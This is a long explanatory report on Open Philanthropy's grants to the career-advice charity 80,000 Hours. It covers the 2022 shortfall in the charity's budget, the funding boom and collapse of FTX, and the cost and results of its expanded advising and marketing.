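# Open Philanthropy's grants to 80,000 Hours and the expansion of 2021 and 2022

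## What did Open Philanthropy give 80,000 Hours, and why in 2022?

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a great deal of good. The name is roughly the number of hours in a working life. Since its founding in 2011 it has tried to steer people towards what it considers the world's most pressing problems, and by 2022 it did so through a website, a podcast, a job board and one-on-one advising calls. It measures its results in "plan changes", which are career decisions that people changed because of its work.

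80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. It had a parent organisation until April 2025. In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours (2023) described itself as a project of the Effective Ventures group, a British and an American charity that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and other projects.

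80,000 Hours gives free advice and depends on donations. Its largest donor by far is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists those who have given more than £25,000. Coefficient Giving is the only one in the top bracket, at over £20 million, and no other donor has given more than £2 million. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Most of it moves through their foundation, Good Ventures, which is why Open Philanthropy says it "recommends" grants.

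### Why career advice counts as AI safety funding

In 2022, Open Philanthropy made its grants to 80,000 Hours under "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", not under its focus area for AI risk. It later renamed this category "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Longtermist grants are intended to improve the long-term future, chiefly by reducing catastrophic risks such as those from AI and pandemics. The team responsible for this category looked for people who could become "helpful partners, critics, and grantees".

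The case for such grants rests on a shortage of people. *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, Coefficient Giving's description of one of the funds that took over this work, notes that relatively few people study these risks or work full-time to prevent them. If that shortage is what limits the field, persuading a graduate to take a job in AI safety builds it much as a research grant does, though less directly and with more uncertainty about what the graduate would have done anyway.

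It would be wrong to count all of this grant money as AI safety funding, even though AI was 80,000 Hours' top priority throughout. *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' public list of its errors, called AI safety "probably the most pressing problem of our time". But it also records an informal poll from early 2020 in which engaged members of the effective altruism community overestimated, by a factor of two to five, how highly 80,000 Hours' staff valued AI careers relative to other longtermist work.

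The wording of the grant pages has changed in the same way as the heading. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing*, an older copy of the page for the June 2022 grant, places the grant under work on "growing and empowering the EA community" (effective altruism). Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2022)* instead describes the community as people focused on reducing global catastrophic risk. A reader who sees only the newer text could miss that growing effective altruism was the stated aim at the time of the grant.

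### The awards from 2017 to 2025

As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy listed 13 awards to 80,000 Hours, totaling about $39.4 million. 80,000 Hours may spend the "general support" awards on any of its work, but the marketing awards only on marketing and advertising.

| Date | Purpose | Amount | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | General support | $1,125,000 | $1,125,000 |
| February 2018 | General support | $510,000 | $510,000 |
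| February 2019 | General support | $4,795,803 | $4,795,803 |
| February 2020 | General support | $3,457,284 | $3,457,284 |
| 2021 | No award | – | – |
| May 2022 | General support | $1,250,000 | |
| June 2022 | Marketing | $3,000,000 | $4,250,000 |
| 2023 | General support | $1,200,000 | |
| April 2023 | Marketing | $2,492,000 | |
| May 2023 | General support | $5,575,238 | |
| October 2023 | General support (two grants, listed as one) | $4,250,000 | |
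| October 2023 | Marketing | $2,400,000 | $15,917,238 |
| October 2024 | General support | $6,600,000 | $6,600,000 |
| February 2025 | Marketing | $2,700,000 | $2,700,000 |

The database lists no grants for 2021 because Open Philanthropy made none to 80,000 Hours that year. 80,000 Hours omits 2021 from the years in which its largest donor gave, and Open Philanthropy's pages for both 2022 grants date its previous support to February 2020.

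Open Philanthropy changed how it set the grant amount several times. For 2018 it had promised the smallest of three sums: $1.25 million, whatever 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017, or enough to bring 80,000 Hours' bank balance to $3.75 million. Open Philanthropy said the money from other donors was the smallest, so the grant was $510,000. By 2020 it was setting the amount by aggregating the judgments of a committee's members. It has not published its method for 2022.

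Only one of the early grants has a published term of more than a year. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)* lists the $4.8 million grant as "over two years". Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures states a term for the 2020 award, but it may still have been meant for more than one year. In the same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, received a grant that MIRI (2020) announced as a two-year award, yet Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* states no term either.

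The MIRI grant also helps explain a discrepancy in the 2020 figures. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2020)* lists the award as $2,893,125, which is $564,159 less than Open Philanthropy's figure. The difference probably comes from a cancelled partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. Karnofsky (2019), in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, announced that Delo would supply around $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to allocate to longtermist grants. Open Philanthropy abandoned the plan after legal charges against Delo. It had already told a few grantees that part of their money came from him, but Tuna and Moskovitz ended up paying for everything.

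MIRI was one of those grantees. It reported a total of $7.7 million, about $6.24 million from the main funders and $1.46 million from Delo, but Good Ventures lists only the $6.24 million. If Good Ventures treated the 80,000 Hours grant the same way, the missing $564,159 was the share that Delo never paid. This is an inference, because Karnofsky does not name 80,000 Hours, but I know of no other explanation that fits both grants.

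### A growth plan that ran short

Open Philanthropy made no grant to 80,000 Hours in 2021, and 80,000 Hours then asked for general support in the spring of 2022. A hiring plan from November 2020 helps explain the timing. 80,000 Hours (2020) proposed to add 4.5 full-time equivalents (FTEs, which count two half-time workers as one) in 2021 and 7.5 in 2022. It had gained about one FTE in 2020, short of its target of 2.5, and it budgeted for only 3.75 in 2021 and 6.5 in 2022.

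To pay for them, it sought $1.73 million in commitments that donors would pay within two years. It expected to reach this total with money already raised and donors it was already talking to, so it made no public appeal, and it did not expect to need to fundraise again until December 2022. Since it thought it had two years of growth covered, it had little reason to ask its largest donor for more, which probably fully explains the missing award.

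The plan went wrong in its second aim, which was for 80,000 Hours to finish 2022 with 12 months of runway, meaning enough reserves to operate for a year without new income. It therefore needed enough money to cover 2021, 2022 and all of 2023. It estimated its 2023 costs by adding a percentage to its 2022 forecast.

80,000 Hours later listed three errors in those calculations. The percentage it added for 2023 was lower than both its historical standard and the growth it expected by the time it wrote the list. It had allowed for no increase in office spending, but then had to modify its office to fit more people. It had also forecast pay rises of 7% between 2021 and 2022, but the actual rises were 15%.

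These errors compound because the reserve target relied on a forecast for 2023 that built on the one for 2022. For a pay bill of $1 million at 2021 rates, the 2022 forecast would be $1.07 million and the actual cost $1.15 million, leaving the reserve $80,000 short for 2022 and at least another $80,000 short for 2023. In general, if *g* is the growth rate assumed for 2023, each dollar left out of the 2022 forecast adds 2 + *g* dollars to the shortfall by the end of 2023. Setting *g* too low increases the shortfall further.

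The core team grew from 14 FTE in December 2020 to 25 in December 2022, close to the increase of 10.25 in the fundraising plan. The bigger problems were the cost per person and how much growth was still to come.

80,000 Hours says it decided "as a result" to raise $1.25 million for general support in mid-2022. Open Philanthropy's May 2022 grant was for exactly that sum and purpose. Open Philanthropy does not mention a shortfall on the grant's page, but given the match, this grant almost certainly filled the gap. The request came about seven months earlier than planned. It was meant to rebuild reserves, and nothing in 80,000 Hours' account suggests that it was about to run out of cash.

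In a separate financial failure in 2021, the accounting software that estimated 80,000 Hours' reserves stopped working properly. Staff did not notice for some months, partly because nobody had made clear whose job it was to check. 80,000 Hours does not give this as a reason for raising the $1.25 million. The failure may have made the shortfall harder to foresee, but that is speculation.

### Why marketing had a grant of its own

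The $3 million grant of June 2022 arose separately, from 80,000 Hours' outreach work. 80,000 Hours had moved a staff member into outreach in 2020, but that did not work out, and in mid-2021 it decided to hire someone new to do the job full-time. That person started in January 2022. By May, the first trials had put the newsletter on course to gain subscribers at four times the previous yearly rate, and 80,000 Hours decided to expand the outreach team and its spending.

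80,000 Hours chose to raise money for marketing in a separate fundraising cycle, and it makes decisions about marketing somewhat independently of its other programmes. Salaries are the main cost of most of its work, whereas marketing takes little staff time and can absorb large sums in advertisements, sponsorships and free books. Marketing spending rose from about $120,000 in 2021 to $2.65 million in 2022, more than the $1.73 million that the organisation had set out to raise for two years of growth. Paying for this from general funds would have used up the reserves that the May grant was meant to rebuild. Separate fundraising also lets donors support the advisers and the podcast without funding advertisements, or cut the advertising budget in a bad year without putting anyone's salary at risk.

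Three months before the grant, *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (Zabel, 2022) listed marketing and advertising for high-quality content among the projects that the team behind these grants might fund next. The team hoped that new kinds of projects would let it "sharply scale up" its total grantmaking. Zabel also worried about measurability bias, a pull towards grants with impressive numbers. Marketing is exposed to this bias because new subscribers can be counted within days, while 80,000 Hours has found that a career change takes about two years on average after someone first hears of the organization.

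Neither 2022 grant has a stated term. The marketing grant is unlikely to have had a long one, because Open Philanthropy made its next marketing award ten months later, in April 2023. It had also made two further general support awards by May 2023. Nothing in the published record supports describing the 2022 grants as large multi-year commitments.

### Small grants in a rich year

Open Philanthropy's support for 80,000 Hours did not peak in 2022, although money for effective altruism was unusually plentiful that year. This was partly because of the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist fund that Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the crypto exchange FTX financed from February to November. Open Philanthropy's two awards to 80,000 Hours in 2022 totaled $4.25 million, less than its single award in 2019. The 2019 grant covered two years, but the total awarded in 2021 and 2022 was still only about half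 the $8.25 million awarded in 2019 and 2020.

Open Philanthropy gave its largest sums after the boom. It awarded $15.9 million in 2023, nearly four times the 2022 total, and almost two-thirds of the money on its list dates from after 2022. Part of the reason is that a bigger team has to be paid every year. In early 2023, 80,000 Hours put its baseline budget, excluding marketing, at $8.8 million for 2023 and $13.7 million for 2024, and planned to add another 12 people. After paying for a top-up and an advertising push during the boom, Open Philanthropy took on the payroll that the expansion had created, with general support awards totaling $11.0 million in 2023.

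### What the grant pages leave out

Open Philanthropy published very little about why it made the 2022 grants. The page for the $1.25 million grant lists the amount, a sentence on what 80,000 Hours does, and the earlier grant and focus area it follows. The page for the $3 million grant has the same kinds of information and adds only that the money is for marketing and advertising.

Open Philanthropy once published far more about 80,000 Hours. When it described its $1.125 million grant of 2017, it named the investigator, Nick Beckstead, and set out the budget (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The money was for four junior hires, salary increases of about 30%, and marketing, with $125,000 for the first year and about $375,000 for the second if the first year's results were favourable. Open Philanthropy explained why it thought the grant was worthwhile and listed its reservations, including that some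 of 80,000 Hours' documents seemed "salesy". It also recorded forecasts that it could check later, such as a 60% chance that 80,000 Hours would hire at least two people in 2017.

Nothing comparable is public for the 2022 marketing grant, which was six times the entire 2017 marketing budget. Open Philanthropy has not published how it arrived at $3 million, what results it expected, or whether any of the money depended on early success. It may well have recorded all of this internally. The reason for the general support grant is public only because 80,000 Hours included its own budgeting errors in a list of mistakes.

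## How did the funding boom and the collapse of FTX affect 80,000 Hours?

Two funders drove the boom. One was Open Philanthropy, which recommended over $400 million of grants in 2021. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger aimed to roughly double that amount in 2022 and triple it by 2025. About $300 million of the 2021 total was for charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health, so most of the money was not longtermist. A little over $100 million was left for everything else, from AI safety to farm animal welfare.

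The other was the Future Fund, which FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched in late February 2022. The FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to give at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle give up to $1 billion. Even the minimum, which a team of four would give away, was about as much as Open Philanthropy had recommended the year before for all its causes outside GiveWell's list.

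### How the Future Fund gave its money away

By its June update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. About $34 million was for effective altruism, more than for any other area, and about $20 million was for AI.

| Channel | Who found the projects | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | Outside people with budgets from the fund | 168 | about $31 million | about $185,000 |
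| Open call | Applicants who answered a public invitation | 69 | about $26 million | about $380,000 |
| Staff-led | The fund's own team | 25 | about $73 million | about $2.9 million |

The team liked regranting best of its experiments. The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. The team screened the grants they recommended for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours. The open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 4% of them. The call took about twice as much time as the team had hoped, and most of the interesting proposals came from people who already worked in the fund's areas or belonged to the effective altruism community.

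More than half the money went to the 25 staff-led grants. Among those for work similar to that of 80,000 Hours, the largest was about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism for conferences, student groups and online resources. Another $5 million paid for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented high school students. The fund gave $1 million through the open call to Non-trivial Pursuits, which helps students plan careers working on the world's most pressing problems.

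The fund also paid for career changes directly. Regrantors made more than 30 grants for training or for moving into a new field, worth between $1,450 and $175,000 each. The largest was for Braden Leach, a law student with another job offer about to expire. A regrantor who had read Leach's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention recommended the grant, and the fund approved it within 24 hours. Leach chose biosecurity over a law firm. 80,000 Hours tries to prompt the same sort of decision with advice alone. It had recommended the Future Fund to readers as a place to work or to apply for money, so the boom probably made some of its advice easier to follow. Nobody has published a count of how many readers followed it.

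### The collapse and Open Philanthropy's pause

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that the Future Fund's team had resigned the day before. In their letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologised to grantees, many of whom would not receive money the fund had promised them.

Open Philanthropy had nothing invested in FTX, but within days of the collapse it paused most new longtermist commitments, including those in the programme that funded 80,000 Hours. It expected many projects that had relied on FTX to need another funder, so it would have to turn down a larger share of requests. It also had less to give, because its available assets lost almost half their value over 2022, according to *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023). The boom was fading before FTX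 failed, and a falling stock market had already led Open Philanthropy to cut its plans for global health midway through the year.

The pause had exceptions for urgent grants, existing commitments and money needed to avoid "costly disruptions to core grantees' work". 80,000 Hours would very likely have qualified for the last exception if it had needed it. None of its awards dates from November or December 2022, and the pause ended around the turn of the year.

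To set a new funding bar, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some from funders linked to FTX, and sorted them into tiers by value for money. It then calculated how much it could spend each year if its capital had to last 20 to 50 years. At a 5% real return, spending about 8% of the initial capital each year would exhaust it in 20 years, and about 5.5% would exhaust it in 50. Open Philanthropy decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, plus fifth-tier grants that met certain conditions, such as needing little staff time to investigate. About 40% of its recent longtermist grants by dollar amount would have passed outright, and another 30% would have passed conditionally.

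Both 2022 grants to 80,000 Hours fell within those 18 months, but Open Philanthropy has not published the tiers. It sometimes ranked parts of one grant separately, because the first million dollars can do more good than the second, so some of even a highly rated organisation's funding could have fallen below the bar. The best public evidence on how 80,000 Hours fared is the steep rise in its awards in 2023. That rise is hard to reconcile with a low ranking, although a funder may keep paying a large team because stopping would be disruptive.

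### Did FTX money reach 80,000 Hours?

80,000 Hours received some of Bankman-Fried's money years before the boom. Its donor list shows that he gave between £100,000 and £400,000 before 2017. Alameda Research, his crypto trading firm, gave between £50,000 and £100,000 over 2018 and 2019. Together, these donations came to at most £500,000, or 1.6% of the £30.9 million that 80,000 Hours had received from all donors by May 2024.

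The donor list includes no gift from the FTX Foundation or its Future Fund. It omits donors who gave £25,000 or less and has several anonymous entries, one for between £1 million and £2 million. 80,000 Hours might also have removed from the list a donor whose money Effective Ventures later returned.

The fund's public grant lists also support this. In July 2022 they had 112 entries, worth about $91 million, and none was for 80,000 Hours. But the fund had made 262 grants and investments by June, so the lists were missing more than half of them and nearly a third of the money.

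After FTX went bankrupt, its estate, which collects money for the exchange's creditors, sought to recover donations from Effective Ventures, the legal home of 80,000 Hours. In December 2023, Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that its British and American charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American charity paid most of this, and *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported that FTX had asked a Delaware judge to approve its part of the settlement.

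*Habryka's quick takes* drew attention to the court filing, and a reader's reply summarised how the American charity had earmarked the money. Most was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker. Another $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, and about $750,000 each was for the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can. The summary does not mention 80,000 Hours. The filing does not break down the British charity's share, about $4.2 million. FTX therefore probably gave 80,000 Hours little or nothing in 2022, but the public record does not rule out a gift.

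Effective Ventures made the repayment with money that had come from FTX or that another donor had agreed to let it use for the settlement, not with 80,000 Hours' other donations. Habryka guessed that this donor was Open Philanthropy. Effective Ventures neither confirmed nor denied this in its announcement.

### Trustees with two roles

80,000 Hours had much closer personal ties to FTX than financial ones. Nick Beckstead, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's early grants to 80,000 Hours, became chief executive of the FTX Foundation. William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. Both were trustees of Effective Ventures' British charity, and so were among the people legally responsible for 80,000 Hours.

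The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry on 19 December 2022. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) identifies the two trustees only by their roles at FTX's charities. It found that people could not always tell whether they were acting for Effective Ventures or for the FTX Foundation. Effective Ventures had rules for managing conflicts of interest but gave trustees no formal training or guidance on recognising them. Until October 2022, it also did not require new trustees to disclose conflicts.

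The Commission found no evidence that either trustee had acted against the charity's interests, or that conflicts over FTX's donations had gone unmanaged. After the collapse, the other trustees excluded the two from decisions about the bankruptcy and set FTX's money aside. Both resigned during the inquiry. Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz, which reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including the leaders of its projects, had known of the fraud Bankman-Fried was later convicted of. Effective Ventures has published only this conclusion and a short description of the work, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the investigation was.

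The inquiry also found that Effective Ventures did not consistently follow or review its financial procedures as its income grew, and that it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. This weakness had more to do with the boom than with FTX. The British charity's income rose from £18.7 million in the year to June 2021 to £140.6 million in the year to June 2022, according to figures published with Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025*. The FTX money it later returned was about £3.3 million, a small fraction of that increase.

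80,000 Hours' largest donor had a similar tie to Effective Ventures. Claire Zabel, of the Open Philanthropy team that funded 80,000 Hours, had been a trustee of the British charity since 2019, according to Effective Ventures' *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*. Zabel was therefore on the board of the charity that housed 80,000 Hours when Open Philanthropy made both of its 2022 grants. The Commission's findings on conflicts concern only the trustees linked to FTX. Zabel may have stepped back from the relevant decisions at Open Philanthropy or Effective Ventures, but neither grant page mentions the overlap.

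### The promotion of Bankman-Fried

80,000 Hours had accepted early donations from Bankman-Fried and had encouraged him to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. It had long written about this path, and he was its most prominent example. It also wrote about having encouraged him and interviewed him on its podcast.

80,000 Hours' *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) announced that the organisation would remove passages that held up Bankman-Fried as a model. By 30 November, 80,000 Hours had also taken down its links to the Future Fund. It kept its profile of Bankman-Fried and the podcast page, with notes about the collapse, so that the public could still see what it had published. It later called its prominent coverage of him "a mistake we deeply regret" and changed how it vets such stories, though it did not describe the new procedure. It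 also regretted some of its handling of the podcast episode.

Better vetting could have made 80,000 Hours more cautious about building its case for a career path around one living person whose fortune was new and hard to check, even if it had not uncovered the fraud, which FTX's customers and investors had missed. The timing made the mistake worse, because 80,000 Hours expanded its marketing sharply from January 2022, and some of the readers it paid to attract that year probably found Bankman-Fried presented as someone to emulate.

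### Three changes of leader

Ben Todd stepped down as chief executive of 80,000 Hours in May 2022, the month of the general support grant, and Howie Lempel took over. When FTX collapsed six months later, Effective Ventures needed someone to handle the legal and financial consequences. Effective Ventures explained in January 2023 that its two charities had not had chief executives before then, and that the heads of projects such as 80,000 Hours had reported directly to the boards. The British charity appointed Lempel as its chief executive on 16 November 2022, five days after the bankruptcy.

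Brenton Mayer became interim chief executive of 80,000 Hours. Lempel did not return, and said in Effective Ventures' *Announcing Rob Gledhill as the new CEO of EV UK* that Lempel's next job would be at Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours named Niel Bowerman as its next permanent head in January 2024 (80,000 Hours, 2024). An interim leader had run it for about 14 months, including all of 2023, when it received its largest awards from Open Philanthropy.

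The collapse also took up other staff time. In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours reported "significant disruption" and much more time spent liaising with managers across Effective Ventures. It did not say how many hours this took or how much work was delayed. It went ahead with its plans to grow, so the disruption seems to have affected staff attention more than finances.

New projects could start within Effective Ventures without setting up their own charities, but sharing a legal structure also exposed 80,000 Hours to an inquiry and a bankruptcy claim over money that was mostly, and perhaps entirely, for other projects. In December 2023, after agreeing to the settlements, Effective Ventures decided to turn its projects into independent organisations, which it expected to take one to two years. 80,000 Hours left in April 2025.

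## What did the expansion cost, and what did it produce?

80,000 Hours spent about $3.15 million in 2020, $3.41 million in 2021 and $6.66 million in 2022. Costs rose by 8% in the first year of its two-year growth plan and nearly doubled in the second.

Hiring was just as uneven. The core team grew by a net 11 FTE over the two years, one short of the hiring plan, and the yearly averages show that nearly all of this growth came in 2022.

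| Average core staff (FTE) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-on-one advising and headhunting | 3.96 | 3.66 | 5.33 |
| Website, research and marketing | 2.94 | 3.01 | 5.76 |
| Podcast | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Job board | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Senior management | 0.74 | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Support, including a share of Effective Ventures' operations staff | 3.21 | 2.92 | 4.38 |
| Total, including small unallocated amounts | 13.82 | 14.46 | 20.72 |

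Annual averages understate late hiring, because someone who starts in October adds only a quarter of an FTE to that year's figure. Even so, staff growth in 2021 fell well short of the planned 4.5 extra staff, partly because of departures. In the online discussion of 80,000 Hours' two-year review, Arden Koehler, who ran the web team, wrote that the team had lost two senior people that year, and that the person who wrote its two most popular articles of 2020 had moved to the podcast.

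It is unclear whether the cost totals include the marketing budget. If they do, higher marketing spending accounts for $2.53 million of the $3.26 million increase in 2022, or 78%, and all other costs rose by only 22%. That looks too low, because 80,000 Hours used 51% more labour that year, counting contractors, and raised salaries by 15%, which together would add about 74% to a pay bill. A weaker pound explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. 80,000 Hours also budgeted $8.8 million for everything except marketing in 2023, more than double the $4.0 million implied for 2022, although it planned to enlarge the team by only about half.

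If the totals leave marketing out, overall spending rose from about $3.5 million to $9.3 million, and marketing made up 44% of the increase. The true share is probably between 44% and 78%.

### Advising, the podcast and the job board

Advising grew faster than any other programme.

| Advising | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 831 | 1,425 |
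| Advising staff (FTE) | 2.16 | 3.35 | 4.75 |
| Calls per FTE | 131 | 248 | 300 |
| Calls per application | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Share of calls counted as worth having | 67% | 73% | 70% |
| Average usefulness rating from users (1–7) | 5.91 | 5.98 | 5.88 |

Advising calls rose fivefold while advising staff slightly more than doubled. The increase was from a low base because 80,000 Hours had missed its 2020 target for them. The resulting 300 calls per FTE a year is only six or seven per working week, and users rated the calls about as useful as before.

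80,000 Hours reported a threefold rise because it counted all one-on-one calls. The 2020 total of 471 included 187 calls for its headhunting service, which found candidates for hiring managers. 80,000 Hours explained in its review of 2023 to mid-2025 that it paused headhunting in January 2021 because early data suggested advising was more cost-effective, and because it was running too many programmes for its size. Some of the growth in advising therefore came from moving effort out of headhunting. The whole one-on-one team grew by only 35% over the two years.

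Dividing total costs among programmes in proportion to their direct staff gives a rough cost of about $2,400 per advising call in 2020. The 2022 figure is between $900 and $1,500, depending on whether the cost totals include marketing.

Applications outgrew the team's capacity. They first jumped in 2021, before 80,000 Hours had a marketing programme, so advertising cannot explain all of the demand. By 2022 there was one call for every four applications, although some calls may have followed applications from the year before. The number of calls then levelled off, at 1,507 in 2023 and 1,317 in 2024, even though applications reached 9,444. 80,000 Hours had raised its bar for accepting applicants, and it named staffing as the main limit on growth.

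The podcast and the job board grew with hardly any new staff. Estimated podcast listening rose from about 125,000 hours in 2020 to 264,000 in 2022, while the number of episodes went from 24 to 30. Clicks on job board vacancies nearly tripled, from about 147,000 to 432,000. The board listed 2.4 times as many vacancies, so most of the increase came from having more jobs to click on. The hiring drive contributed little to either result, though 80,000 Hours did pay to advertise the podcast on social media and in podcast apps.

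### What the marketing money bought

*80,000 Hours has been putting much more resources into growing our audience* (Bella Forristal and 80,000 Hours, 2023) described how the marketing programme spent its first year's money. Forristal was the programme's only staff member for most of 2022.

| Marketing in 2022 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Free books | $1,040,000 | 39% |
| Sponsored creators | $910,000 | 34% |
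| Digital advertisements | $338,000 | 13% |
| Not itemised | about $362,000 | 14% |
| Total | $2,650,000 | 100% |

80,000 Hours paid YouTube channels, podcasts and newsletters to mention it. These sponsorships were its largest source of growth, and one brought in around 18,000 newsletter subscribers. Most of the digital advertisements targeted students and graduates of leading English-speaking universities. Forristal did not publish results for each marketing channel, because performance could vary by up to a couple of orders of magnitude even within one channel and might not carry over to other organisations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which parts of the budget worked best.

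The books went to new newsletter subscribers, who could choose *Doing Good Better*, *The Precipice* or 80,000 Hours' own career guide. When a reader asked how many books 80,000 Hours had sent, Forristal answered 36,000, then later corrected this to 46,000, blaming a spreadsheet error. That makes the cost about $23 per book. More than half of the orders were for the career guide, which was also available as an ebook. If the 46,000 includes many ebooks, each printed copy cost more.

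Forristal thought the books' value came mostly from people reading them, and less from their use as an incentive to sign up. In a survey of recipients, 89% said they had read at least some of their book and 38% said they had finished it. 80,000 Hours cautioned that both figures need adjusting downwards, because keen readers are more likely to answer the survey and people may overstate how much they read.

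About 167,000 people joined the newsletter in 2022, compared with 30,000 in 2021. Dividing the extra $2.53 million by the extra 137,000 subscribers gives about $18 each, or $11 without the books. Both figures are crude:

- They credit marketing with the whole increase, although 80,000 Hours had also redesigned its website prompts in late 2021 to get more visitors to sign up.
- They ignore people who left. The list grew by only about 107,000 in 2022, which raises the cost to about $24 per subscriber gained.
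- They use a weak year as the baseline. 80,000 Hours had gained almost 87,000 subscribers in 2017, when its entire budget was about $0.73 million.

One headline result, Forristal's report of a record 1.98 million website visitors in the last quarter of 2022, is almost certainly wrong. 80,000 Hours' yearly figures list 1,981,694 unique visitors for the whole of 2022, so both numbers can be right only if almost everyone who visited that year did so in the last three months. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the annual total into a sentence about the quarter. The last quarter may still have been a record.

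### More visits, little more reading

Cillian Crosson, a reader of the two-year review, pointed out that people were not spending much more time on the website. Engagement hours fell from 108,737 in 2020 to 86,820 in 2021, then rose 38% to 119,647 in 2022, which was only 10% more than in 2020. Even without the free books, the marketing budget had grown more than tenfold.

Forristal's main reply was that most of the spending came in the second half of 2022, after some small trials. Engagement in the second half of the year rose by 59% from 2021 to 2022, and by 50% from 2020 to 2022. Comparing second halves also avoids most of the distortion from early 2020, when lockdowns and a viral article about COVID-19 brought 80,000 Hours unusually heavy traffic. Forristal agreed that 50% was still far less than the growth in the budget.

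The two growth rates are hard to compare, though, because paid marketing started from almost nothing and the website already had a large unpaid audience. The cost of each extra hour is more informative. Leaving out the books, 80,000 Hours spent about $1.49 million more on marketing in 2022 and gained about 32,800 engagement hours, or one for every $45. Forristal's early estimate was that people had also spent tens of thousands of hours reading the free books, possibly more than 100,000. Including the cost of the books and 100,000 hours of reading lowers the cost per extra hour to $19. 80,000 Hours as a whole spent between $15 and $21 per engagement hour that year, depending on which costs are counted.

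Forristal also replied that people who arrived through marketing were, on average, less interested in the advice. 80,000 Hours' own traffic figures strongly support this. Total visits rose by 60% in 2022, from 2.76 million to 4.42 million, while visits longer than 30 seconds fell by 8%, so their share of all visits dropped from 41% to 23%. Some of the short visits may have been successes, because a person can order a free book and join a newsletter in under 30 seconds, and Forristal had aimed more to reach new people than to hold their attention.

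Koehler explained that 80,000 Hours had stopped updating its website's popular career guide in 2019 and marked it as out of date, after which people spent far less time on it. The surge in 2020 hid this decline. Older articles also tend to fall in search rankings, so engagement would probably have dropped further in 2022 without any marketing, which makes $45 an hour too high an estimate.

Forristal's last point was about delay. A career change usually takes about two years, and many newcomers also need a while to start reading seriously. If delay were the main explanation, engagement should have caught up by 2024. The newsletter roughly doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, to about 563,000 subscribers, but engagement hours on the website rose by only 31%. Some of that rise came from a new edition of the career guide, which 80,000 Hours released in 2023. Weekly engagement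 was about 30% higher over the next six months. Delay explains some of the weak result in 2022, but the newcomers' lower interest probably explains more.

In the same discussion, 80,000 Hours compared marketing with its other programmes and described it as "significantly less cost effective per dollar, though not necessarily per FTE". Marketing used about one full-time equivalent (FTE) in 2022, so it could look poor per dollar but excellent per FTE. A member of Open Philanthropy's community-building team commented on 80,000 Hours' *80 000 hours is hiring for a marketer* (2022) that one digital marketer could put a lot of funding to good use. Value per FTE matters most when money is plentiful and good staff are scarce, as many in effective altruism believed was the case in 2022.

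### Risks and mistakes

Forristal acknowledged that marketing could do harm. Effective altruism might grow too fast and lose what was distinctive about it, or attract people it had no useful work for. Repeated advertisements could annoy people, and 80,000 Hours could limit how often someone saw an advertisement on one platform, but not across all of them. Forristal had surveyed people about some very frequent advertisements but did not trust the results because the sample was small and biased. A poor first impression could also put people off ideas they would have accepted with a better explanation.

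The risk with the clearest evidence was that marketing would make the community less diverse. Many of the most successful placements were with YouTube channels about science and engineering, or with creators who cover productivity and entrepreneurship, and these audiences are heavily male. 80,000 Hours considered diversity when choosing creators, but Forristal acknowledged that it had not prioritised it over reach. When sign-ups are the measure of success, marketers tend to spend more on reaching the kinds of people who already sign up.

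The book giveaway had smaller errors. 80,000 Hours sent an email with the wrong instructions for claiming a book, and about 3,250 people clicked on them before it sent a correction. Another fault let 1,700 people order books without joining the newsletter. At the average price, those books cost about $39,000. 80,000 Hours was not sure that this was a loss, since the orders seemed to come from people who wanted to read the books. It attributed some of the errors to having a fairly new employee in charge of a major programme.

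### The retreat from paid advertising

80,000 Hours kept spending for two more years. In August 2022, it hoped a new marketer could help it reach five to ten times as many readers. By 2024, annual website visits were 2.3 times their 2021 level.

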